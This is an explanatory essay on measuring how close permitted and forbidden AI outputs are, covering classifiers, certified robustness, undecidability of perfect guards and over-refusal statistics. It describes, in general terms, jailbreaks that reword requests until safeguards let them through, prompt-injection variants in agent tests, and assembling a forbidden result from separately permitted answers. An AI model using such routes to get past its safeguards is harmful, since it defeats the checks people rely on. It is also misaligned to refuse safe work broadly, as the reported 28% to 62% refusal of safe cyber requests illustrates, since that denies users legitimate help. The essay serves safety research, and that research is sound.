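# Edit distance between permitted and forbidden AI outputs as a measure of how hard a safety boundary is to hold

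## What it means for an edit to separate a permitted output from a forbidden one

Companies that offer AI systems to the public set safety policies that permit some outputs and forbid others. The division between the two is a policy's boundary. Many forbidden outputs look nothing like anything the policy permits, but some differ only slightly from a permitted output. The difference may be one region of a photograph, one group of atoms in a molecule, a few more lines in a program that demonstrates a software flaw, or one false claim in an otherwise honest appeal.

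Edit distance is how much must change to turn one output into another, under a stated way of counting changes. Its use as a safety measure rests on the plausible idea that safeguards will probably struggle where a tiny edit carries an output across the boundary and cope where only a large edit does. This idea leaves open what to count, where the edit happens and which outputs to compare. A boundary can also be hard to hold in more than one way.

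### How a system holds a boundary

Developers usually enforce a policy with a classifier, a program that sorts requests or outputs into permitted and forbidden. A typical classifier scores each item and compares the score with a cutoff. The distance between the two is the item's classifier margin. Developers also train the model itself to refuse some requests. Refusing something the policy permits is called an over-refusal. A jailbreak is an input that causes the opposite failure, in which a system produces what its safeguards exist to block. Testers report an attack success rate, the share of jailbreak attempts whose output they judge forbidden.

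Much of cybersecurity, for example, is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. A scan that helps a defender find a flaw can also help an intruder find it. In 2026, the AI company Anthropic divided cyber requests to its model Claude Fable 5 into four categories. Prohibited use includes ransomware and other malware. High-risk dual use includes writing exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to gain something, such as access to a machine. Low-risk dual use leans towards defence, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. Benign use includes debugging and patching. The classifiers are meant to block prohibited and high-risk requests and allow benign ones. Anthropic expects to allow many low-risk requests but still blocks a large fraction of them.

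Those blocked low-risk requests fall into a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that a developer blocks on purpose to catch more of the harmful ones. Classifiers miss some dangerous content, and some users trick them, so Anthropic lets a request through only if it looks very clearly safe. As a result, users see the model turn down reasonable questions. The company's biology classifiers work the same way, and Anthropic says a less capable model handles the requests they block. Neither margin is an edit distance, because a permitted sentence can differ from a forbidden one by a single character and still score far from the cutoff.

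### Five ways to measure the gap

The most familiar measure counts characters. The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein introduced it in 1965, for work on error-correcting codes. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. To compute it, let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of string a and the first j characters of string b. Then D(i, 0) = i, D(0, j) = j, and otherwise

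D(i, j) = min { D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c },

where c is 0 if the i-th character of a matches the j-th character of b, and 1 if it does not. The three terms stand for a deletion, an insertion, and a match or substitution.

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) change "summer's" to "winter's" in Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?", which gives a harmless pair for measuring edit distance. Only "summ" changes, to "wint". The two fragments share no letters, so each of the four positions needs a substitution and the distance is 4. Another of their variants, "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?", is 9 edits from the original, with one for the small "i", six for the mangled verb and two for the digits in "5umm3r's".

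One can instead count larger units, such as words or tokens, which are the chunks of text that language models process. Counted in words, the winter line is one change from the original and the misspelt line is three.

Structural similarity compares items by their parts and how those parts fit together. Chemists compare fragments of molecules, and programmers can compare the syntax of two pieces of code. The simplest version divides the number of parts two items share by the number of distinct parts that appear in either. With words as the parts, the winter line scores 7/9 against the original and the misspelt line scores 5/11. The winter line is closer to the original by every measure so far.

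Difference in effect, or what changes when somebody uses the output, reverses that order. A reader mentally corrects the nine edits in the misspelt line and still understands Shakespeare's compliment, whereas the four edits in the winter line change the meaning.

Distance between embeddings is meant to measure difference in meaning automatically. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a text, an image or a molecule, so that items with similar content tend to get similar lists. The distance between two embeddings u and v is usually one minus the cosine of the angle between them, 1 − u·v / (|u||v|), which is 0 when they point the same way. Embeddings track human judgement better than counts of overlapping words do. Morris and colleagues cite correlations of 0.782 and 0.865 with human ratings for two sentence encoders on a standard benchmark.

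That still leaves room for large mistakes. Morris and colleagues examined two programs that try to fool text classifiers by swapping words for near neighbours in an embedding space. One of them turned a "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". The researchers asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 means "agree", and the two programs averaged 3.28 and 2.70. They didn't ask only how similar the sentences were, because people may give a high similarity rating to sentences that share most of their words but mean different things.

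The last measure is remaining work, the skill and effort a person still needs to turn a permitted output into a forbidden result. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) had security experts rate it for software flaws on a four-level scale called the Task Weaponization Score. Remaining work can rank pairs of outputs in the opposite order from a character count. Suppose a homework tutor is allowed to explain a method but not to give the answer. A student asks for 17 times 3, and the tutor replies, "To multiply 17 by 3, multiply 10 by 3, multiply 7 by 3, and add the two results." The forbidden reply, "51," is 78 character edits away, but the student can work it out in a few seconds. Another student asks for the thousandth decimal digit of pi and gets a sentence with a question mark where the digit should be. That reply is one edit from the forbidden one, but a student with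 only pencil and paper would need an enormous calculation to find the digit.

The remaining work depends on who is doing it and with what tools. A student with a computer, for example, can find the digit of pi almost at once. Anthropic makes the same allowance in a draft scale for jailbreak severity. In its hypothetical example, a jailbreak that let a model find the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, counts as severe. The same discovery today scores zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

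### Why someone has to choose the features

The measures give different results because they count different features, and nothing in the outputs determines which features should count. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point in his 1972 essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity". His seventh stricture challenges the idea that two things are more alike the more properties they share. If a property is a class of things, and a universe contains only two of the tutor's hints and one forbidden answer, then any two of these belong together to exactly two classes, the class of just those two and the class of all three. Each hint therefore shares two properties with the other hint and two with the forbidden answer.

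A larger universe does not make any pair closer than another. With n things, a class that contains a given pair may include or leave out each of the other n − 2, so every pair shares exactly 2^(n−2) properties.

The physicist Satosi Watanabe reached the same result through predicates, the descriptions that can be true of a thing, and named it the theorem of the ugly duckling. By this count, an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans. One duckling may well stand out on a short list of features, such as a real comparison might use. But if we extend the list to include every feature that "and", "or" and "not" can build from the ones already on it, any two ducklings that differed at all will differ on exactly half of the features. The duckling stood out only because of which features were on the original list. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, traced this kind of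 relativity to logic and language.

Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, calls the conclusion "barely believable" and avoids it by weighting properties by how natural or important they are, instead of just counting them. The psychologist Amos Tversky had already proposed a formula for weighted similarity, which the blog post *Similarity* (2010) describes: the similarity of a to b is θf(A∩B) − αf(A∖B) − βf(B∖A), where A and B are the sets of features of the two things, f measures how much a set of features stands out, and θ, α and β are weights. If α and β differ, a can be more similar to b than b is to a. This asymmetry is useful for describing boundaries because turning a finished answer into a hint is a different job from turning a hint into an answer, even though the Levenshtein distance is the same both ways.

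Goodman had considered weighting by importance but doubted that it would give philosophers a reliable basis, since importance shifts with context and interest. At an airport, for example, which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them. A bystander notices shape and colour, the pilot cares about weight, and the passenger cares about where the bag is going and whose it is. Biologists met this problem in practice in the 1960s and 1970s with "numerical taxonomy", which was meant to classify organisms by algorithm, without theory. *Similarity* recounts that a different choice of components produced different groups. Biologists also had to choose a cutoff. Bacteriologists tended to pick 70% similarity, and other biologists picked anything from 90% to 99%.

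Distance can still be useful. Goodman himself compared similarity with motion, which makes sense once someone fixes a frame of reference. A safety policy can supply part of that frame because it specifies some of the features that matter. A developer can therefore change the distance between two outputs by rewriting the policy, without changing either output, and the decisive feature may lie outside the output. Anthropic says that legitimate high-risk cyber work differs from harmful work in who is doing it and under what authorisation. A hired tester and a criminal could ask for exactly the same program, in which case any distance computed from the text alone would be zero.

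### Which edit, and which pair

A user can reword the request, the system's output can change, or the user can edit the output afterwards, by hand or with another tool. These edits can differ in size. Asking the tutor to "give" the answer instead of "explain" it changes one word of the request and may change the whole reply. Remaining work covers only what the user does afterwards, when the output has left the system and its classifiers can no longer act on it. A jailbreak usually starts with an edit to the request. The attacker wants the same forbidden output and changes the wording, or the surrounding conversation, until the safeguards let it through. This does not directly depend on how close that output is to a permitted one. A study that measures distances between requests therefore cannot replace one that measures distances between outputs.

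The separation between a set P of permitted items and a set F of forbidden ones is the smallest distance d(p, f) between any p in P and any f in F. It can be much smaller than the average distance. For example, if a hundred permitted items are each paired with a forbidden one, and 99 of the pairs are 50 edits apart while the other is one edit apart, the average distance within the pairs is 49.51 but the separation is 1.

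The smallest distance between a permitted and a forbidden output matters most against deliberate misuse, because an attacker who can choose which outputs to target will look for the closest pair. It also matters for mathematical certificates, which guarantee that a classifier's answer stays the same within a given edit distance. If that distance reached across the boundary, the certificate would guarantee a wrong answer. For ordinary users, who are not searching for weak points, the typical distance is probably the better guide. The minimum can fall but not rise as a set of outputs grows, so a study with 10,000 items will tend to report a smaller separation than a study with 50, even under the same policy. Almost any policy that covers text will have some pair one character apart, if only because a digit or a "not" can decide whether an output is permitted, so the smallest character distance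 over all possible outputs would hardly distinguish one kind of harm from another.

### Adversarial examples and contrast sets

Researchers have studied small edits near a boundary for more than a decade, mostly as adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model. The early examples were pairs of images that looked identical to a person but received completely different labels from a classifier. Morris and colleagues observe that text has no true equivalent, because a reader can always tell two different strings apart. Anyone attacking a text classifier therefore has to define which changes count as small, and the results depend heavily on that definition. When Morris and colleagues kept one attack's search method but tightened the similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar check, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Much of the original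 success had come from edits that altered the meaning or broke the grammar.

An adversarial edit changes the model's decision but not the correct label. A small edit can also change the correct label, in which case the model should change its decision but may not. This second kind of edit matters at least as much for a boundary between permitted and forbidden outputs. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) built tests of this kind in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They had experts slightly alter items from ten existing datasets, usually so that the correct answer changed. For instance, a caption that correctly described two dogs in a pair of photographs was changed to describe two cats.

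Gardner and colleagues defined the local decision boundary around an item x as the set {(x′, y′) | d(x, x′) < ε}, that is, every input x′ within a small distance ε of x, together with its correct label y′. A contrast set is any sample from this set, and a model is consistent on the sample only if it labels every item correctly. A matched pair, two items kept as alike as possible with one permitted and one forbidden, is about the smallest possible contrast set. The definition works for any distance d. Gardner and colleagues chose not to give a formula for d and relied on the experts' sense of what was similar but meaningfully different, which is roughly what one would expect from Goodman's argument.

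Models did worse on the contrast sets than on the original tests, by up to 25% in some cases. Either the closeness of the items or the loss of crude shortcuts could explain the drop. The original datasets had gaps that let models score well with such shortcuts, and Gardner and colleagues designed the new items to fill those gaps. They also warn that contrast sets have only negative predictive power, meaning the sets can show that a model has the boundary wrong near an item but not that it has the boundary right.

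### Three separate claims

"Hard to hold" can mean at least three things, each of which gives a testable claim. The first is that small distances cause classification errors, so the system lets forbidden items through or refuses permitted ones even when nobody is trying to fool it. The second is that small distances raise jailbreak rates. The third is that defending a boundary where distances are small requires more over-refusals, wider safety margins and more work checking doubtful cases.

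Any of these could hold without the others. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats ordinary safety and resistance to jailbreaks as related but separate properties, and tests each system on unmodified prompts before testing it under attack. Two systems with similar scores on the unmodified prompts may differ substantially in how easily attackers get past their safeguards, and a system with a lower starting score may lose less under attack. A system can also refuse legitimate requests without letting forbidden outputs through. Of the seven closed-weight models (models whose developers keep the internal parameters private) that Saebo and colleagues tested, five refused every unsafe cyber request but also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. Some jailbreaks, meanwhile, may work regardless of the distance between permitted and forbidden outputs. Anthropic's draft severity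 scale gives a higher score to a technique that works across many tasks, and a technique that worked on every task would work whether that distance was large or small.

Showing that narrow gaps cause errors also requires ruling out other explanations. A topic with narrow gaps may also have few training examples, or developers may guard it unusually closely, and either could change the error rate regardless of distance. Distance also has to be measured independently of the classifier under test. If researchers call two items close because the classifier confuses them, closeness will predict confusion by definition and explain nothing. No published study appears to have measured distance across image editing, chemistry, exploit code and persuasion and compared it with jailbreak rates. The evidence comes from separate fields that use different measures, and most of it bears on only one of the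 three claims.

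## What theorems say about close classes and classifier errors

The claim that small distances cause classification errors is partly geometric. If every permitted item is far from every forbidden one, a classifier has room to switch its answer between them without getting any item wrong, but there may be no such room if the two kinds are close together. Researchers who work on image classifiers have proved theorems about both cases. Each theorem applies to a particular distance and makes assumptions about the items that text and code often don't meet. Other theorems, from the theory of computation, show that no filter can decide certain boundaries exactly, whatever the distance across them.

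### What a wide gap guarantees

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call two classes r-separated if every item in one is at least 2r from every item in the other. They proved that for any r-separated classes, some classifier gives each item its correct label and gives the same label to everything within distance r of that item.

The proof builds the classifier. Let P be the set of permitted items and F the set of forbidden ones, and let

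f(x) = [d(x, F) − d(x, P)] / 2r,

where d(x, F) is the distance from x to the nearest forbidden item and d(x, P) is the distance to the nearest permitted one. The classifier permits x if f(x) is positive and forbids it if f(x) is negative. For a permitted item, d(x, P) is 0 and d(x, F) is at least 2r, so the score is at least 1. Changing the item by a distance t can alter each of the two distances by at most t, so the score falls by at most t/r and stays positive as long as t is less than r. Suppose that every permitted text is at least 10 edits from every forbidden one. After four edits, a permitted text is still within 4 edits of P and at least 6 edits from F. Its score is at least (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2, and the classifier still permits it.

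This reasoning works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, including Levenshtein distance. Under this inequality, the distance between two items is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

Some researchers suspected that accurate image classifiers had to be fragile, because different classes might lie very close together or even overlap. Yang and colleagues measured the smallest gaps between images of different classes in four standard datasets and compared them with the size of the changes that attackers typically make in experiments. They used the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1.

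| Image collection | Typical attack size | Smallest gap between classes, training images | Smallest gap, test images to training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The gaps between training images range from about 3 to 36 times the attack size, excluding a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy pictures. Closeness therefore could not explain why these classifiers failed under attack. Yang and colleagues note that they measured only samples of the possible images, so a larger sample could contain closer pairs. They argue that such pairs must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets.

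A wide gap between permitted and forbidden items makes a good classifier possible but not easy to find. The classifier in the proof uses the distance to every permitted and forbidden item that could ever occur, so building it requires knowing all the answers in advance. A real classifier has to generalise from examples. The most robust training methods that Yang and colleagues tried did much better on their training images than on new ones. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reaches a similar diagnosis and stresses the amount of training data. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) shows that, in the worst case, a neural network must be exponentially large to classify well-separated classes correctly, even if nobody attacks it.

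For text, there is usually no gap between the permitted and forbidden classes. If a permitted and a forbidden text are one character apart, r can be at most 1/2, and the theorem guarantees nothing about a text with even one edit. Counting edits in larger units helps only if changing a single unit can't turn a permitted text into a forbidden one. Molecules can have the same problem, because a very small structural change sometimes has a very large biological effect, which chemists call an activity cliff. For photographs, ℓ∞ distance depends only on the largest change to any pixel, so completely repainting one small region counts as a large change, while a faint tint over the whole picture counts as a small one.

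Developers of text classifiers seek out close pairs. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a safety classifier trained on synthetic prompts, includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in topic, vocabulary or form, "differing only in intent". These prompts can't be used to estimate how common close pairs are in ordinary use, because the developers made them to be close, but their inclusion shows that the developers expect mistakes on such pairs. If two prompts differ in intent but have identical wording, the distance between them is zero and the theorem is not useful.

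### How close pairs force errors

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, worked out the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve when an attacker can change each item by a distance of up to β before the classifier sees it. If a permitted item and a forbidden item are within 2β of each other, the attacker can usually move both to the same point between them. The classifier has to give that point one label, so it gets at least one of the two items wrong.

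Given n permitted and n forbidden items, call a permitted item and a forbidden item a linked pair if the attacker can push both to a common point. If M is the largest number of linked pairs that can be formed without reusing an item, the best possible classifier makes exactly M errors among the 2n items, so the minimum error rate is M/2n. Bhagoji and colleagues proved a general version for continuous distributions in terms of optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible.

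The bound on the error rate depends on how many pairs are close and how many edits the attacker can make. The smallest distance determines only when errors become unavoidable. Take the earlier example of a hundred pairs, one of them a single edit apart and the other 99 each 50 edits apart, and suppose that texts from different pairs are all much further apart. An attacker who can make one edit forces an error rate of at least 1/200, or 0.5%. With 24 edits the bound is still 0.5%, because making 24 edits to each text in a pair can't close a gap of 50. With 25 edits, the two texts in every pair can be turned into the same text, so no classifier can do better than random guessing.

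Bhagoji and colleagues compared this bound with real classifiers. They took 2,000 images from each of two classes in MNIST, in CIFAR-10 and in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. They used ℓ2 distance, the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. The trained classifiers made more errors than the bound requires, and the difference grew as the attacker was allowed to make larger changes to the images.

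A wider gap between two classes does not reliably make the boundary between them easier to defend. An attacker needs a much larger reach to make CIFAR-10 hopeless to classify than MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, so its two classes are better separated. Yet CIFAR-10 was the hardest to defend, since training against attacks stopped working there at a reach of only 1.5, compared with 3.8 on MNIST and 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST. CIFAR-10 also has more varied pictures, and the researchers used a different network for it, so these three collections cannot settle what distance contributes.

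Yang and colleagues note that bounds of this type are zero for standard image datasets at the attack sizes researchers usually test. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends the approach to many classes and other ways of scoring mistakes.

The theorem holds for any distance, including edit distance, but it assumes that an item keeps its original label after the attacker changes it. This assumption fits someone who rewords a forbidden request and still wants the forbidden answer. It fits outputs less well, because if edits turn a forbidden output into one that the policy permits, a classifier that lets the result through is correct. The bound is therefore more informative about attempts to disguise a request than about the distance between two finished outputs.

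### Errors in random noise and the nearest mistake

One can also measure the distance from an item to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) related this distance to the classifier's error rate on randomly corrupted images, which is much easier to measure.

Suppose we add Gaussian noise to an image, which means shifting every pixel value by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the classifier gets a fraction μ of these noisy copies wrong, and its boundary is a flat plane, then the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

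d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a fraction μ of the area to its left. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is 2.33σ away. For an error rate of one in a million, the distance is about 4.75σ. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 10,000 only about doubles the distance.

These distances are much smaller than the noise. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and with σ = 0.1 a typical noisy copy lies 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.54 from the original. At an error rate of 1%, the nearest mistake is only 0.23 from the original, more than 20 times closer. Random noise rarely produces it because almost all directions lead elsewhere, but an attacker can search for the right direction.

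Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues analyzed them with a classical theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If the error rate in noise is at least μ, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This holds for any classifier, whatever the shape of its boundary, but the distances are measured from the noisy images, not the clean one.

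In experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distances from clean images to errors were also close to those predicted by the flat-plane formula. For one photograph of a panda, with σ = 0.08, an ImageNet classifier labelled 0.1% of noisy copies as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. A search for any kind of error found one at 0.024, where the classifier labelled the image an indri, a kind of lemur. So errors can be much closer than the formula predicts. Ford and colleagues also report an exception in the other direction, in which a specially trained MNIST classifier resisted small attacks but handled noise no better.

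The relation assumes ℓ2 distance, Gaussian noise, and noise that never changes the correct label. An image classifier may meet all three assumptions. Text, code and molecular formulas don't, because their symbols can't be changed by fractional amounts. One could add noise to their embeddings, but the result might not correspond to any real sentence or molecule. The formula also has no term for the gap between permitted and forbidden items, so two flat classifiers with the same error rate in the same noise have their nearest mistakes at the same distance, however far apart the classes are. Still, the relation is a reason for developers not to take comfort from a low rate of random errors.

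### Guarantees counted in edits

In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) proved a guarantee measured in edits. Their method takes an ordinary classifier and a sequence, such as the bytes of a program file. It makes many copies of the sequence, deletes each element of each copy at random with probability p, uses the classifier to label what is left of each copy, and returns the majority label.

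If an attacker substitutes r elements, the random deletions remove all r of them with probability pʳ. Whenever that happens, the leftovers are exactly what they would have been without the attack. The attack can therefore lower the winning label's share of the vote by at most 1 − pʳ. If the share was μ before the attack, it is at least μ − 1 + pʳ afterwards. With two classes and equal thresholds, the label survives as long as this is at least 1/2. Huang and colleagues proved that the same limit covers insertions and deletions, which gives a certified Levenshtein radius of

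r* = ⌊ log(3/2 − μ) / log p ⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose p is 0.995, so about one byte in 200 survives, and 99% of the copies get the same label. Then log(0.51) / log(0.995) ≈ 134.3, so no attacker can change the answer with 134 or fewer edits. In practice, the method estimates μ from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a chosen high probability.

The radius is at most log(1/2) / log p, even when the vote is unanimous. In malware detection tests on a collection of Windows programs, the typical radius was at or near this maximum.

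| Share of bytes deleted | Ceiling from the formula | Median certified radius, in bytes | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no certificate | no certificate | 98.9% |
| 90% | 6 | 6 | 97.1% |
| 95% | 13 | 13 | 97.8% |
| 97% | 22 | 22 | 97.4% |
| 99% | 68 | 68 | 98.1% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 137 | 96.5% |
| 99.9% | 692 | 688 | 83.7% |

The ceiling on the certified radius depends on how much the method deletes, not on how different harmful programs are from harmless ones, so the radius does not measure the width of the boundary. A radius of 137 bytes was also only about 0.06% of the median file. On a second collection of programs, deleting 99% of the bytes reduced accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%.

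A radius of this size can still be useful. When Huang and colleagues ran a widely used set of hand-written malware rules, 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes. They also tested six published attacks with no limit on the number of edits. Four of the six succeeded less often against the deletion method than against the alternatives, although four of the six made far more edits than the method could certify. Moving the voting thresholds raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes at the same accuracy, but weakened the guarantees on harmless files. This suits malware detection, because attackers have little reason to make a harmless file look harmful.

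Malware fits the method's assumptions fairly well, since an attacker who edits a malicious file normally wants it to stay malicious. Sentences fit less well because changing one word can reverse their meaning. Huang and colleagues give the example "He likes cat", which is one word away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". A guarantee that covers one changed word would force a sentiment classifier to give all three the same label, and at least one would be wrong.

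If a permitted text and a forbidden text are k edits apart and a classifier labels both correctly, their certified radii must add up to less than k. Otherwise some text within both radii would have to receive both labels. If the texts are one edit apart, both radii must be zero. A small edit distance between the classes therefore limits the radii that anyone can truthfully certify, which is probably the best-supported link between edit distance and difficulty in this literature.

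Later work has applied the method to ordinary text. *CERT-ED* (2024) extends it to tokens and to more than two classes, and *AdaptDel* (2025) makes the deletion rate adaptable. *AdaptDel* uses the example of sorting news articles by topic. A certificate does little harm there, because an article about sport is still about sport after a few words change. But changing one word may change whether a safety policy permits a text.

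Kezins (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, argues that a ball of fixed radius around a prompt has no clear meaning, and so rejects input distance. Kezins instead drew a region around known toxic prompts in the classifier's internal representation and asked whether the classifier flags every point inside. For all three classifiers tested, every box-shaped region contained points that the classifier would let through, even though the classifiers scored well on ordinary tests. Such a point need not correspond to any sentence a person could type, so the number of usable points may be smaller.

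### When small steps add up

Many tests and filters treat two items as equivalent if the distance between them is at most some threshold ε. In *What Counts as the Same Task?*, Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026) proved that such a threshold preserves a property, such as who should receive a payment, if and only if the property stays constant along every chain of items in which each item is within ε of the next.

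To prove the theorem in one direction, note that if each link preserves the property, so does any chain of links. The other direction holds because a link is a chain of length one, so if every chain preserves the property, each link does too. The theorem assumes only that the distance is symmetric, so it applies to distances based on character counts or embeddings.

How restrictive the condition is depends on which items one includes. In the set of all possible texts, with a threshold of one character, every text connects to every other, because one can delete the first text letter by letter and then type the second. Only properties that all texts share stay the same along every such chain, so no policy that permits some texts and forbids others can be based on a character threshold over all texts. The threshold can work in a restricted set. When the property is "permitted or forbidden",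 the condition means that every permitted item is more than ε away from every forbidden one.

Someone could build an embedding that satisfies the condition by keeping the relevant property separate, but Shahriyar and colleagues see no reason why ordinary embeddings would satisfy it. They tested four embeddings on variants of 64 simulated office tasks, such as paying an invoice. Some variants added a hostile note but left the task unchanged, so they still validly tested whether an AI agent would do its job. Others changed a fact that defined the task, such as the payee. The researchers set each threshold so that 95% of a separate set of harmless edits fell within it.

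With a distance that compares texts token by token, the thresholds accepted only 55% to 76% of the variants with a hostile note, all of which kept the task the same, but 75% to 100% of the variants that changed the task. Adding a note moves an invoice further in the embedding space than replacing the payee does. A stricter threshold did not help. In one setting, it rejected all 640 variants with a hostile note and still accepted 32 of the 128 that changed the task.

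These errors distort measured attack success rates. Under one threshold, an attack appeared to succeed against a model called Mistral on all 64 tasks. On 38 of them, every counted success came from a variant in which the task had changed. Shahriyar and colleagues built their cases to expose such failures, so the percentages do not show how often they occur in practice. They also compared each variant only with its original and did not chain edits. Still, an embedding distance that puts a new payee closer to the original than an extra note cannot serve as a general measure of how near an output is to a boundary.

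### Boundaries that no filter can decide exactly

So far, any classifier that exists mathematically has counted as possible. But a filter has to be a program that finishes and gives an answer, and for some policies no such program is always right.

A policy might forbid any program that would ever print the word "swan". For any program Q, we can write a new program that runs Q silently and prints "swan" if Q finishes. The policy forbids the new program exactly when Q finishes. We could therefore use a perfect filter to determine whether any given program finishes or runs forever, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends the result by showing that a policy based on any property of what programs compute is undecidable, unless all programs have that property or none do.

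Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) applied Rice's theorem to language models in *LLM Censorship*. A model can write programs, so a filter that judges its output by what the code would do has to solve an undecidable problem. They acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and output, but add that checking what programs do is also very hard in practice, as the long struggle to detect malware suggests.

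Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) generalized the result in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. They define a guard as a program that blocks or passes each output, and call it exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. For a model that can produce every finite string, they proved that an exact guard is possible only when the policy is decidable, and always possible then. Under an undecidable policy, any guard makes infinitely many mistakes, because if there were finitely many, someone could list and correct them to make the guard exact. A guard that blocks everything forbidden under such a policy must therefore also block infinitely many permitted outputs.

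They apply this to policies that forbid all false statements of arithmetic and to policies that judge a program by the actions it takes. They also apply it to messages that would lead a reader to do harm, but only for an idealised reader who carries out any encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They say this is not a theorem about persuasion.

Edit distance plays no part in any of these results. Under a policy that bans one word, permitted and forbidden texts can differ by a single character, yet a program can enforce the policy perfectly by scanning for the word. Conversely, if we wrote every program with each character repeated a hundred times, any two different programs would be at least 100 edits apart, but their behaviour would be just as undecidable, because anyone can strip out the repetitions. The theorem of Yang and colleagues still guarantees that some function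 sorts these longer programs perfectly, but no computer can calculate that function.

Amer and colleagues limit what they claim about real systems. Any model with a maximum output length can produce only finitely many outputs, so an exact guard exists in principle as an enormous table. No general method produces the right table from the length limit, but that does not make a particular guard impossible or even resource-intensive. They also describe ways around the problem. If every program is certain to stop within a known number of steps, one can run it and observe what it does. If the policy forbids specific actions, a monitor that can inspect and block each action before it happens enforces the policy exactly.

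A guard can also make infinitely many mistakes and still have a low error rate. If a list of outputs covers 99.9% of ordinary use, a guard could pass the permitted outputs on the list and block everything else. It would never let a forbidden output through, and it would wrongly block a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. Such a guard exists for every policy, decidable or not, but someone has to find out which listed outputs are permitted. Its mistakes would affect people with unusual requests.

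A guard with a low average error can fail badly against attackers because they do not pick outputs at random. Amer and colleagues write the expected loss per use as at least ασλ, where α is the chance that the user is an attacker, σ is the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ is the smallest loss that results. If one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time, and each success causes at least $1 million of damage, the expected loss is at least $50 per use. The guard's average error rate does not appear in the formula. All three quantities must be measured or assumed, and the formula applies equally to decidable policies.

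Learning a boundary from examples is a separate difficulty. Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026), in *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, consider a learner who sees an endless stream of examples, some from a target language and some from a harmful one that may overlap with it. They prove that no learner can always work out the safe set, which is the target language without the harmful part.

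The proof uses integers as the strings. The harmful set contains zero, the positive even numbers, and perhaps some negative numbers. Whenever the learner settles on the right safe set for the examples so far, an adversary reveals that one more negative number is harmful. If the learner at some point never finds the right safe set again, the adversary reveals no more harmful negative numbers and the learner stays wrong. Otherwise, every negative number eventually turns out to be harmful, and the learner guesses wrong infinitely often.

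Each possible harmful set in this sequence differs from the next by a single number, so the learner can never be sure which one is correct. This is closeness between candidate boundaries rather than between outputs on either side of one boundary. The proof also relies on infinitely many candidate boundaries and an adversary who chooses the order of the examples. Anastasopoulos and colleagues identify some tractable cases, and a developer may be able to ask an expert about a doubtful case, which their learner cannot do.

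### Forbidden wholes made of permitted parts

All of these results are about single outputs. Glukhov and colleagues observed that a user may be able to combine several permitted outputs into something the policy forbids. For example, the homework tutor from earlier might refuse to state 17 times 23 but answer smaller questions. A student who learns that 17 times 20 is 340 and that 17 times 3 is 51 can add them to get 391. Neither answer breaks the rule, and a filter that sees them in separate conversations has no basis for connecting them.

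The distance between single outputs cannot capture the risk that a user will assemble a forbidden result from permitted outputs, because that result never appears as an output. A suitable measure would have to compare the forbidden result with whole collections of permitted outputs and measure how much work it takes to join them. That work varies enormously. Every forbidden text consists of permitted letters, as Glukhov and colleagues note, but a person who knows which letters to put in which order already has the text. The user needs to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together, and many users don't. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that the practical risk has to be assessed case by case.

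A filter that checks a user's whole history could catch some combinations of outputs, but it would require more monitoring and would miss whatever the user obtains elsewhere. Amer and colleagues do not analyze combinations, so even their exact guard, where one exists, would guarantee only that each output is permitted on its own.

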